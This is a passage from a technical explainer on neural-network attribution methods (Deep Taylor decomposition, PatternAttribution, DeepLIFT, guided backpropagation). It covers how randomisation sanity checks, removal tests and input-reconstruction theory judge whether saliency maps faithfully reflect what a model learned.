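| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 and −1 | Basic rule |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | w² rule |
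| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | Positive-only rule |

Montavon and colleagues choose the root according to the values that the inputs can take. For inputs that can be any number, they use the nearest root, which divides the output in proportion to the squared weights (the w² rule). For inputs that come from a ReLU, and so cannot be negative, they lower only those with positive weights until the unit reaches zero. Inputs with negative weights keep their values, so they get no score (the positive-only rule). For pixels, which have a minimum and a maximum, Montavon and colleagues derive another rule that takes both limits into account.

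These steps work for a network with one hidden layer whose units add up to the output. In a deeper network, a unit's relevance also depends on the layers above it. The last premise is therefore a relevance model, in which a unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by a factor. Montavon and colleagues argue that this factor depends only weakly on the layer below, so they treat it as a constant. They can then use the positive-only rule at every layer except the first.

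In the three-unit network, this approximation gives x₁ the wrong sign. The positive-only rule assigns the whole output to h₁, so the relevance of h₁ equals f, which is −x₁ + 3x₂ near (2, 1). The relevance model replaces this with h₁ multiplied by the constant 1/3, which is (x₁ + x₂)/3. Both expressions equal 1 at this input, but as x₁ increases, the first decreases and the second increases. Expanding the first around (0, 0) would have given relevances of (−2, 3), the same as the basic rule.

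To avoid the constant factor, Montavon and colleagues also trained a small model to predict each unit's relevance. They compared this approach with the constant-factor one on images that showed a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9, using a network trained to detect digits 0 to 3. The two approaches produced heatmaps of similar quality. They judged Deep Taylor maps to be more complete than maps of the squared gradient. But in the one-layer version of this experiment, every method they tried put most of its score on the correct digit, so the task gave little evidence about which method was more faithful.

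### Does the theory single out a rule?

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined what happens when the expansion is exact at every layer. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. The expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf proved that expanding layer by layer does not make this region larger.

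Sixt and Landgraf then considered how the root points change with the input. If the root points stay fixed for small changes in the input, the final scores are gradient × input, using the true gradient and measuring the input from the root point instead of from zero. If the root points move with the input, the scores also depend on how fast they move. Because the theory hardly limits this movement, Sixt and Landgraf concluded that it could justify any map.

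They also checked where the usual rules place their root points, using a small network with random weights and 1,000 inputs. Each of the four rules they tried put some root points in a region with a different gradient, where the expansion is not valid. Some root points gave the same output as the original input, so they could not explain any of it. This one untrained network refutes a general guarantee, but it does not show how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

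Montavon and colleagues had presented the constant factor as an approximation, so a proof about the exact expansion does not make their rule useless, but it does remove the theoretical reason to trust it. Exact expansion with fixed root points leads back to the gradient. Anything cleaner requires either moving root points or an approximation, and whichever is chosen needs its own evidence.

People often choose rules by how the maps look. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview in which LRP's developers advise users to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him".

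One defence of the positive-only rule is that it locates relevant objects particularly well, as Arras and colleagues found on the questions about computer-generated scenes described earlier. They suggested that the known problem, that its maps ignore the later layers, might mainly affect very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. The map highlighted other regions when they changed the question, but it did not visibly change when they kept the question and explained a wrong answer.

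As with guided backpropagation, the question can guide the map to the right object through the forward pass alone. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone altered the final layers so that the model answered "sphere" instead of "cube", the map would not reveal it. The location test and the class test therefore measure different things, and the positive-only rule passes only the first. (Long chains of positive weights tend to lose information about the class.)

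*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers a different justification for the αβ rules, which Deep Taylor decomposition had covered only for α = 1 and β = 0. It describes a game in which two players trace a route from the output back to the inputs, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. When the players choose steps at random in proportion to the contributions, an input's αβ score equals the output times the difference between two weighted frequencies, which measure how often routes reach the input on each player's turn. The result is exact for ReLU networks and needs no root points. But it also holds for the positive-only rule, which gives x₁ the wrong sign, so a score can have an exact meaning in terms of routes and still poorly predict the effect of changing an input.

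### PatternAttribution: learning the root points from data

PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues published in 2018, learns its root points from data. They worried that even the true weights of a linear model can mislead a reader. They separate an input into a signal, which the model should detect, and a distractor, which it should ignore.

Suppose x₁ contains the signal s plus a distractor d, and x₂ contains only d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s. With s = 2 and d = 3, the inputs are 5 and 3, and gradient × input gives them scores of 5 and −3. The weight on x₂ is as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁, although x₂ contains no signal. It is useful only because it lets the model subtract the distractor.

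To find the signal, PatternAttribution estimates how much each input tends to change when the unit's output changes. Sixt and colleagues write this estimate, for a unit with weights w and inputs h, as

a = cov[h]w / (wᵀcov[h]w),

where cov[h] is the covariance matrix of the inputs over a dataset. The backward pass then replaces each weight wᵢ with wᵢaᵢ. These products add up to 1, so each unit passes on all of its relevance. If s and d are uncorrelated in the example, x₁ changes by 1 on average when the output changes by 1, while x₂ shows no average change. Thus a = (1, 0), and the scores are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

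This correctly shows which input contains the signal, but it describes the model less well than the weights do, because setting x₂ to 0 changes the output from 2 to 5. The weights are misleading only if we read them as showing where the signal is in the data. PatternAttribution's map also depends on the dataset. If s and d were correlated in another dataset, x₂ would get a nonzero score for the same model.

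### DeepLIFT: differences from a reference input

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, divides the difference between the network's output at the actual input and its output at a reference input, which the user chooses, such as all zeros or a blurred copy of the image. The method runs both inputs through the network and records how much each unit changes between them. In the backward pass, the simplest version (the Rescale rule) replaces the derivative of each ReLU with a finite difference, the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Finally, it multiplies the signal at each input feature by that feature's difference from its reference value.

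This solves the saturation problem in the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from the reference 0 to the input 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The finite difference is ½, so x receives ½ × 2 = 1, the full change in f.

In the three-unit network, the reference (0, 0) gives the same (−2, 3) as the basic rule. Without biases, every ReLU starts from zero at this reference, so its finite difference equals its true derivative, which is 1 if the ReLU is active at the input and 0 if it is not. With the reference (0, 1), only x₁ differs from the reference, so it receives the whole change of 1 − 4 = −3, which is also the measured effect of removing x₁.

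Conservation is more useful here than it was for LRP. Suppose only one input differs from the reference. If a method's scores add up to the difference in output and unchanged inputs score zero, the changed input's score must equal its effect. When several inputs differ, there are again many ways to divide the total.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues criticize DeepLIFT as well as LRP for lacking implementation invariance. Their example pairs the function they used against guided backpropagation with another way of computing it:

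A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Their inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, when both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ for each network, with (0, 0) as the reference where a method needs one.

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
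| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Basic LRP rule, bias left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Basic LRP rule, bias included | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Positive-only LRP rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Drop in output when the input is set to 0 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The objection therefore depends on how a version of LRP handles biases. With the bias in the denominator, the basic rule equals gradient × input, which is the same for equivalent networks. The inputs' scores then add up to 2 instead of 1, because the bias receives −1. Leaving the bias out of the denominator brings the inputs' total back to 1 but makes their scores depend on the implementation.

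Getting the same map from both networks doesn't guarantee that it is right either. The positive-only rule gives x₂ a score of 0 in both, although removing x₂ would double the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider dependence on the implementation a fault because training might produce either network by chance, for example from a different random starting point. The scores would then reflect something that doesn't affect what the model does. Sarpong and Commey are more permissive. They argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, including assumptions about what to conserve, and that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

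Someone who wants to describe the computation itself has a reason to accept different scores. Network B subtracts the 1 from x₁ alone, and DeepLIFT lowers only x₁'s score, from 3 to 2. Network A subtracts the 1 from the combined total, and DeepLIFT halves both scores. The first hidden unit also has different values, 3 in network A and 2 in network B, so a researcher studying what each component does should expect different answers.

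This defence fails when people read input scores as effects. Any change to x₁ or x₂ has the same effect in both networks, so if a method gives the two networks different input scores, at least one set must be wrong as a prediction of that effect. For x₂, DeepLIFT gives −1 in network B, which matches the measured drop, but −0.5 in network A.

The defence is stronger for scores of hidden units, because researchers can change a unit's value and measure the effect. But a rule can depend on the implementation without describing it correctly, as with x², where detaching one factor alone changed the result.

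## Randomisation tests: does the map depend on what the model learned?

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps change when a network gets random weights or learns from shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation did badly on both, and researchers have since used these tests to accept or reject many other methods. But part of the original result came from a bug, and critics have questioned how much failing them proves.

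### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues ran their main experiments on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and on two smaller kinds of network, one convolutional and one fully connected. They trained the smaller networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing.

They randomised the weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they re-initialised the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and continued until no learned weights were left, which took 17 steps for Inception. In the single-layer version, they re-initialised one layer and left the others trained, to see how much the map depended on that layer. After each step, they computed a new map for the same image and compared it with the original using four measures:

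- Spearman rank correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels by score.
- The same correlation for absolute values, which ignores whether a score is positive or negative.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two maps patch by patch.
- The correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each part of the maps.

Identical maps score 1 on every measure. Adebayo and colleagues checked that unrelated maps score about 0 by comparing the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. The average score was within 0.002 of zero each time.

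The second test randomises the training data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. These labels had no connection with the images, so the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

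The table gives the results. GradCAM makes a coarse map from the activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation.

| Method | Cascading randomisation | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
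| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the digit's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change at any step | Map changes, but most of the digit still has positive scores |
| Guided GradCAM | No change at any step | – |

Gradient × input and integrated gradients passed or failed depending on the measure. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The measures that ignore signs stayed high, and a viewer could still make out a bird in the map after several steps of randomisation. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the input's structure dominates such a product even when random numbers replace the gradient.

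They also noticed that guided maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no model. Convolution can produce such edges without training. Suppose an untrained network slides a filter with weights −2 and 1 along a row of six pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Where the brightness is uniform, the ReLUs receive −1 or −5 and are inactive. At the edge, the ReLU receives −2 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 3 and is active. The true gradient is therefore (0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0), which is nonzero only at the two pixels beside the edge. Adebayo and colleagues derived the same behaviour for a one-layer network with a 3 × 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active, and this pattern changes at edges. A map that outlines the object is therefore poor evidence of learning, even if it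 is the true gradient.

### The bug, and what survived it

A bug in the 2018 code kept the maps of guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM identical even after randomisation reached the early layers. Sixt and colleagues got different maps when they repeated the experiment, and they confirmed the bug.

Such a result would be very surprising in correct code, because guided backpropagation ends by multiplying the signal by the first layer's weights, so new first-layer weights should give a new map. In the three-unit network from the earlier sections, the guided map for f at the input (2, 1) is (1, 1), the input weights of h₁. If we change those weights to (1, −0.5), h₁ remains active and the map becomes (1, −0.5).

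Changing the output weights can leave the guided map unchanged except for its scale. In the same example, replacing the output weights of f with those of the second logit, g, changes gradient × input from (−2, 3) to (−10, 9) but only doubles the guided map. Re-initialising the output layer therefore has the same effect on a map as explaining a new class with random weights, so this step of the cascade also tests class sensitivity.

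The insensitivity to upper layers remained after the correction. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer of VGG-16 still did not change its guided maps, and that several relevance rules had the same problem. A later section explains why.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also found that guided backpropagation, deconvnet, Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution and one combination of LRP rules were insensitive to the weights of the higher layers of VGG-16. They treated re-initialised weights as a realistic bug, since faulty code could reset part of a model before anyone uses it. These methods would be of little help in finding such a bug.

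Even a map that changes is useful for debugging only if people notice the change. In the same study, 54 people took the role of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predicted breeds, and maps made with the true gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. The participants clearly rejected a model whose output layer had random weights, but their reason was that the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps.

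Another model in the study had learned to rely on the background. For each type of map, most participants said it did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the model. The study did not include maps from surrogate rules. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also caution that people may rely more on maps in tasks where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

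### The argument in three premises

The case against a method that fails the parameter test can be set out as follows:

1. A faithful map depends on the model's weights.
2. Re-initialising the weights changes the computation enough that a faithful map would look different.
3. The similarity measure detects this difference.

If all three are true, a method whose maps stay similar is not faithful.

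The critics accept that a faithful map depends on the weights, though it has to respond to a change in the weights only when that change affects what the network computes. For example, if we double all the weights and biases in one layer of a ReLU network and halve the weights applied to its output, the network computes the same function as before, so a map of the inputs' effects should stay the same. Most of the dispute is about how much randomisation changes the computation and how researchers measure the change in the map.

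### Does randomisation change what the map should show?

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so a correct map could highlight the digit for both. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of dataset confounds the test, because it determines both what the model learns and which images the researchers explain. They see a similar problem in ImageNet, where images often show one centred object.

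Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained network and a random one should have different maps:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect whether it was missing.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another learned to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
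- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso, so the network had to ignore the other photograph. It reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation and the true gradient both passed. In the examples shown, the guided map for a trained network differed from the map for a random one. In the tasks with two objects, the guided map highlighted the object that determined the label. The digit and shape networks make a particularly good comparison because both are trained and both process the same image.

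These results show that guided maps can depend on learned weights, but they don't show which layers matter. The networks in each comparison could differ in all their layers, including the early ones. A network that has learned to ignore the baboon may have few active units where the baboon appears, and the forward masks alone would then keep it out of the guided map. The results are therefore compatible with the finding that guided backpropagation ignores the upper layers. A more direct test would give a single network one output for the digit and another for the shape, and check whether the guided map changes with the output. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye and tried only two methods.

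Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise cascades that start at the output because they leave the lower layers intact for most of the test. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can respond to it either, so the pixel should get a score of zero both before and after randomisation. These shared zeros make the two maps more alike.

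Large activations also tend to remain important. Suppose the last trained layer has two equally large groups of units, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. A unit in the next layer takes a sum of all the activations, using new random weights. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the small ones have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. This limit rises when small activations outnumber large ones, reaching 25% when there are a hundred times as many.

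Skip connections preserve even more of the computation, because they carry a layer's input past the randomised weights. Binder and colleagues re-initialised single layers in ResNet-34, a classifier with skip connections, and found that its 1,000 logits before and after were still clearly correlated. A faithful map should also stay similar when the output hardly changes. The logit comparison is good evidence because it doesn't rely on any attribution method, but it applies to randomising one layer rather than the whole network.

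Another of their experiments is less convincing. They kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest and computed LRP maps. The maps still highlighted a fish's outline and a golfer's ball, and gave little relevance to a lake or the grass. Binder and colleagues attribute this to the intact lower layers. But critics of LRP say that many of its rules ignore the upper layers, which would produce the same maps. Measuring how removing pixels affects the randomised network's output would help distinguish these explanations.

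These arguments explain why maps can stay partly similar, but not why a faithful map would stay almost identical after the output layer is randomised. The same units may still be important, but their contributions will have new sizes and often new signs. A faithful map that shows signs should reflect these changes, as gradient × input did in the three-unit example.

Binder and colleagues also object that a randomised network is unlike any model people would use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment of their 2020 study by comparing trained networks. They computed maps for clothing images using a network trained on clothing and networks trained for other tasks. The table shows the average rank correlation between the maps over 190 images.

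| Network compared with the clothing network | Guided backpropagation | True gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, trained on digits | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| Same architecture, trained on birds and dogs | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 0.25 | −0.002 |

The guided maps for the clothing and digit networks were similar, although the networks had learned different tasks. But the low correlation for the network trained on birds and dogs shows that guided maps don't depend on the image alone. The true gradient's correlations are all close to zero, but this is not necessarily a sign of quality, because noise would also produce correlations near zero.

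### Does the similarity measure detect the right change?

SSIM favours noisy maps. When it compares the same patch in maps A and B, one of the factors it uses is

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches and σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances (the full formula also has small constants). Unrelated patches have a covariance of about zero, so the score is close to zero too. A method that ignored the model and drew fresh random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect result on the test.

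Noise can also make a method look more sensitive than it is. Suppose every map is a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on the weights, plus independent noise for each network. If the pattern and the noise both have variance 1, the covariance between two maps is 1 and each map has variance 2. The factor is then 2 / (2 + 2) = ½, whereas without the noise it would be 1. The noisy method gets a better result even though the only informative part of its map never changes.

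Binder and colleagues argue that this gives the true gradient an advantage, because gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this advantage. They averaged each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomised the network starting from the input. The similarity scores rose strongly for gradient methods and hardly changed for guided backpropagation and the positive-only relevance rule.

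However, averaging reduced the largest gap between methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise it removes explains only about a tenth of the gap. Averaging also changes the methods being tested, because SmoothGrad works by averaging gradients over noisy images.

The second test by Hedström and colleagues compares how complex the map is before and after randomising every layer. They sort the scores into bins and compute the entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins and low when most are in one. They report the relative increase in entropy, assuming that a random model should have a less orderly map. On this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the true gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result.

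This ranking isn't evidence that guided maps depend more on the weights, because entropy ignores where the scores are. If a map of four pixels changes from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1), every score has changed but the entropy is the same. A method whose map moved from the dog to the background could therefore appear not to depend on the weights at all. Hedström and colleagues found that random scores, which should come last, ranked above real methods such as GradCAM in some settings.

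Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable results after tiny changes to the images or weights and clearly different results after disruptive ones. They compared the tests on 16 combinations of networks, datasets and attribution methods. In every combination, one of the two new tests was the most reliable, but no test scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. No attribution method was consistently the best. Every method they tried, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that changed at least somewhat when they randomised the network, so all of them pass if passing only requires that the map change.

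Ignoring the signs of scores can hide a real change, which is the opposite of the problem noise causes. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly showing that integrated gradients passes the cascading randomisation test if the comparison keeps the signs.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised an Inception network and computed integrated gradients with and without the last step, multiplication by the input. The SSIM was about twice as high with the multiplication, so much of the maps' apparent insensitivity to randomisation came from the image.

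Kokhlikyan and colleagues got a different result for text when they repeated the experiment on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The maps changed with or without the multiplication, and the median similarity was close to zero. BERT represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the token's score is the sum of those numbers' scores. The researchers suggest that positive and negative values cancel in this sum, which removes most of the input's structure.

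A method can therefore fail the randomisation test on images and pass it on text. This explanation does not apply to guided backpropagation, which does not multiply by the input. Its maps resemble the image for another reason, which Nie and colleagues address in their theorem on input reconstruction.

### Removal tests and scenes with known objects

Binder and colleagues investigated because randomisation and removal tests gave conflicting results. They used three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each map, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches one by one with blurred versions and measured how quickly the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did much better than the true gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

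This is evidence that guided maps can find pixels that matter to a trained model, but it doesn't show that the maps depend on the upper layers. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and blurring it will usually lower the score of the predicted class. A map that highlights the object whichever class we ask about can therefore do well on this test. The test also uses only the order of the map's highest scores, so it doesn't check whether the map correctly shows evidence against the class.

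Researchers can use computer-generated scenes to check whether a map picks out the right object from several. Arras and colleagues built their CLEVR-XAI benchmark from 10,000 such scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects of varying colour, material, size and shape, placed at random on a plain grey surface. The program that generates each question also records which objects are needed to answer it, so the pixels that a map should highlight are known. The benchmark includes questions about a single object and another 100,000 that can involve several, for example by asking the model to count or compare them.

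The benchmark has two scores. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total relevance that falls on the relevant objects, and relevance rank accuracy is the share of its highest-ranked pixels that fall on them. Neither score requires a map to cover the whole object, because a network may recognise it from one part.

Arras and colleagues prefer this approach because it tests the actual model on ordinary inputs, whereas randomisation changes the model and blurring patches creates images unlike those it was trained on. They also consider it natural for an ordinary classifier to have similar maps for different classes, since it detects the same features whichever class we explain and combines them only in the last layer. In CLEVR-XAI, the question affects the hidden layers, so different questions should produce different maps.

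As reported earlier, guided backpropagation located single objects better on average than the true gradient, and much better than deconvnet. This doesn't conflict with its failure on the randomisation test, because the question can affect its map through the forward masks, which deconvnet ignores. The comparison assumes that a correct map lies on the relevant object, which is reasonable for these scenes but can fail for photographs, where a classifier may recognise a cow partly by the grass.

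### Comparing routes instead of maps

*Playing the Network Backward* proposes comparing the backward computations directly. It represents αβ relevance rules as random routes from the output to the inputs. A map shows only where the routes end, so two networks could have similar maps even if their routes pass through different units.

We compare the route probabilities in the two networks using the Hellinger distance. For every possible route, we multiply its probabilities in the two networks and take the square root. The sum of these values is the overlap B, and the distance is H = √(1 − B). H is 0 if every route has the same probability in both networks, and 1 if no route occurs in both.

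H rose sharply as soon as the cascade randomised the first layer, then levelled off near its value for two completely random networks. The maps kept much more structure. After full randomisation of ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the map from the αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of all the methods. On VGG-16, the correlation for the ε rule was 0.341. Across individual images, H had almost no relationship with the similarity of the maps.

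The routes are therefore sensitive to the weights, but the map loses much of this sensitivity by summing all the routes that end at the same pixel. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that the maps still fail the original test. Someone who looks only at a heatmap cannot see the routes, so does not benefit from their sensitivity.

A large distance is also easy to produce. Suppose every route in one network goes through hidden unit a, and every route in another goes through hidden unit b. In both, two thirds of the routes end at x₁ and the rest at x₂. The maps are identical, but H = 1. The two could even be the same network with its hidden units listed in a different order, which would compute the same function. The path test can therefore show that two networks route signals differently, but not that they behave differently or that the routes explain their behaviour.

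### What a pass or a failure justifies

The conclusion depends on which part of the network changed:

| Change | If the map stays the same | If the map changes |
|---|---|---|
| New output weights, or another class | The map can't explain why the model prefers one class to another | The output layer affects the map, but the scores may still have the wrong size or sign |
| New upper layers, with the lower layers kept | The method ignores the upper layers, provided that the pixels' effects on the output have changed | The upper layers affect the map, though perhaps only through noise |
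| All weights new | The map shows nothing that the model learned, unless both networks respond to the image in the same way | Some learned weights affect the map, perhaps only those near the input |
| Training labels shuffled | The map doesn't show what the model learned about the connection between images and labels | Training on different labels affected the map, but the map may still be wrong |

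Passing one of these tests rules out only a particular kind of insensitivity, and pure noise passes most of them. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the parameter test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all. A lower similarity score is not a reason to prefer one passing method over another.

A failed randomisation test can justify a firmer conclusion if researchers also measure how randomisation changed the model. They could remove the same pixels from the input to the original and randomised networks and compare the effects on the output. If the effects are similar, the map should stay the same. If they differ, an unchanged map must be wrong about those effects in at least one of the networks.

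The method would have produced the same map for the trained and randomised networks, so the map gives us no reason to believe that the trained network works one way rather than another, even if it happens to be right for the trained network and wrong only for the randomised one. For guided backpropagation, this problem applies mainly to the upper layers, which turn detected features into a decision.

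## Input reconstruction: why guided maps resemble the image

Guided backpropagation often produces a map that looks like a line drawing of the input image. Nie and colleagues argued in 2018 that this happens because the method partly reconstructs its input. They proved this for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and argued less formally that trained networks behave in a similar way.

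### Averaging random filters

The proof concerns a small convolutional network with an input layer, one layer of filters followed by ReLUs, and an output layer. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Let y be the pixel values in one patch of the image, w the weights of one filter, and v the output weight that connects this filter, at this patch, to the chosen logit. The logit is the sum of v · max(0, wᵀy) over all filters and patches.

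In the backward pass, each unit receives a signal v. If the unit passes the signal on, it adds v times its filter w to the map at the patch's position. With many filters, the total at a patch is close to the number of filters times the average contribution. Since v and w are independent, that average is the product of the average signal passed and the average filter.

A random filter is equally likely to point in any direction, but it fires on the patch only if wᵀy is positive, so the active filters all lie on the same side as y. Their sideways components cancel, while their components along y add up. If we count inactive filters as zero, the average filter is

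(c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the length of y and c/√(2π) is about 0.4c. For a patch with values (3, 4), which has length 5, the average is 0.4c × (0.6, 0.8). It points in the same direction as the patch.

Half of the output weights are negative. Guided backpropagation sets these to zero, so the signal it passes also averages c/√(2π). The true gradient keeps them, and on average they cancel the positive weights.

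| Rule | Average signal passed | Average filter | Expected map at the patch, per filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0 | c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖ | 0 |
| Deconvnet, no pooling | c/√(2π) | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | c/√(2π) | c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖ | c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖ |

Deconvnet ignores whether a filter fired, so the filters it uses point in all directions and average to zero. Both factors are nonzero only in guided backpropagation. It puts the patches back in their places and adds up the overlaps, which produces a picture of the input.

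The other two rules leave only random fluctuations. For the true gradient, these fluctuations accurately describe how the logit depends on the pixels, because that dependence is itself random in a random network.

The guided average is the same for every logit because the positive parts of the output weights have the same mean, even though the weights themselves differ. In a random network with enough filters, the guided maps for all classes are therefore nearly identical.

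### The image itself, or normalised patches?

Nie and colleagues conclude that the guided map is proportional to the image, assuming that every patch has the same length ‖y‖ and ignoring the image's borders. Photographs don't meet the first condition, because a patch of bright sky is a much longer vector than a patch of shadow. Without the equal-length assumption, the theorem gives a sum of patches, each rescaled to length 1.

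The difference matters in flat regions. Take a row of six pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and let each patch contain two neighbouring pixels. Rescaling the patches and adding them up gives

0.71, 1.41, 0.90, 1.69, 1.41, 0.71.

The end pixels are low because only one patch covers them. Away from the ends and the edge, the dark and bright regions both have the value 1.41, although the bright region is five times as bright in the image. The contrast between them appears only as a dip and a peak at the edge. Software often stores pixels as deviations from an average, in which case a flat region keeps its sign but still loses its strength. Even before any training, then, the exact expectation is closer to a line drawing than to the photograph.

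### Why small filters matter

An average describes the map only if there are enough filters to make the fluctuations small by comparison, and small patches need fewer filters. Under the same assumptions, we estimate that the picture is about √(MN/p)/π times as strong as the noise at a typical pixel, where N is the number of filters, p is the number of values in a patch and M is the number of patches that cover each pixel.

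Nie and colleagues tested this on a 224 × 224 pixel photograph of a tabby cat with three colour channels. Their random convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, with a stride of two pixels. Each patch has 147 values and about 12 patches cover each pixel, so the estimated ratio is 1.5. The guided map showed the cat, while the true gradient and deconvnet gave noise.

In a fully connected network, every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, so there is a single patch with 150,528 values. With 4,096 hidden units, the estimated ratio is 0.05, and all three methods produced noise.

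The researchers then shrank the image to 64 × 64 pixels and raised the number of hidden units to 70,000. The guided map improved but was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters. The estimate doesn't fully explain this result, because it gives a ratio of about 0.75 for both networks. One likely reason is that the convolutional network processed the full-size image, which has 12 times as many pixels, and a viewer's eye averages out noise across neighbouring pixels.

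*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (Deng, Zou et al., 2021) also reports that existing backpropagation methods don't produce readable pictures for models without local convolutions.

### What the pooling positions contribute

Guided backpropagation can reconstruct an image even if the network has no max-pooling, but deconvnet needs max-pooling because the pooling positions are the only information about the image that reaches its backward pass.

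Suppose max-pooling compares a filter's responses to two neighbouring patches, y₁ and y₂. The filter responds more strongly to y₁ if wᵀ(y₁ − y₂) is positive. By the same averaging as before, the filters that deconvnet puts back at y₁ add up to a vector along y₁ − y₂, and those at y₂ add up to a vector along y₂ − y₁. These contributions average to zero when the patches are identical, so the map shows the contrast between patches that differ, as they do at an edge.

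When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, deconvnet's map changed from noise to a recognisable image of a cat, while the other two maps hardly changed. In a VGG-16 with random weights, which has several pooling layers, both deconvnet and guided backpropagation reproduced fine details of the image.

The theory extends to deep random networks like this one by treating all the upper layers as a source of output weights. The signal that reaches a first-layer unit is a sum of many random weights multiplied by signals from above, so it is roughly normal with mean zero, like v. This approximation requires wide layers because it ignores the influence of any single weight on whether the next unit fires.

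Mahendran and Vedaldi had already tested the parts of the backward pass by building eight versions of it, which differed in whether they used the stored pooling positions, used the ReLU masks and discarded negative signals. The image's edges appeared only in the versions that discarded negative signals. The masks made the pictures considerably sharper. The pooling positions helped a little, but with the guided rule the object was still clear when every value went to the centre of its pooling region instead of its stored position.

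This agrees with the theorem. The true gradient uses the same masks and positions as guided backpropagation, so it has the same information about the image, but its positive and negative signals cancel.

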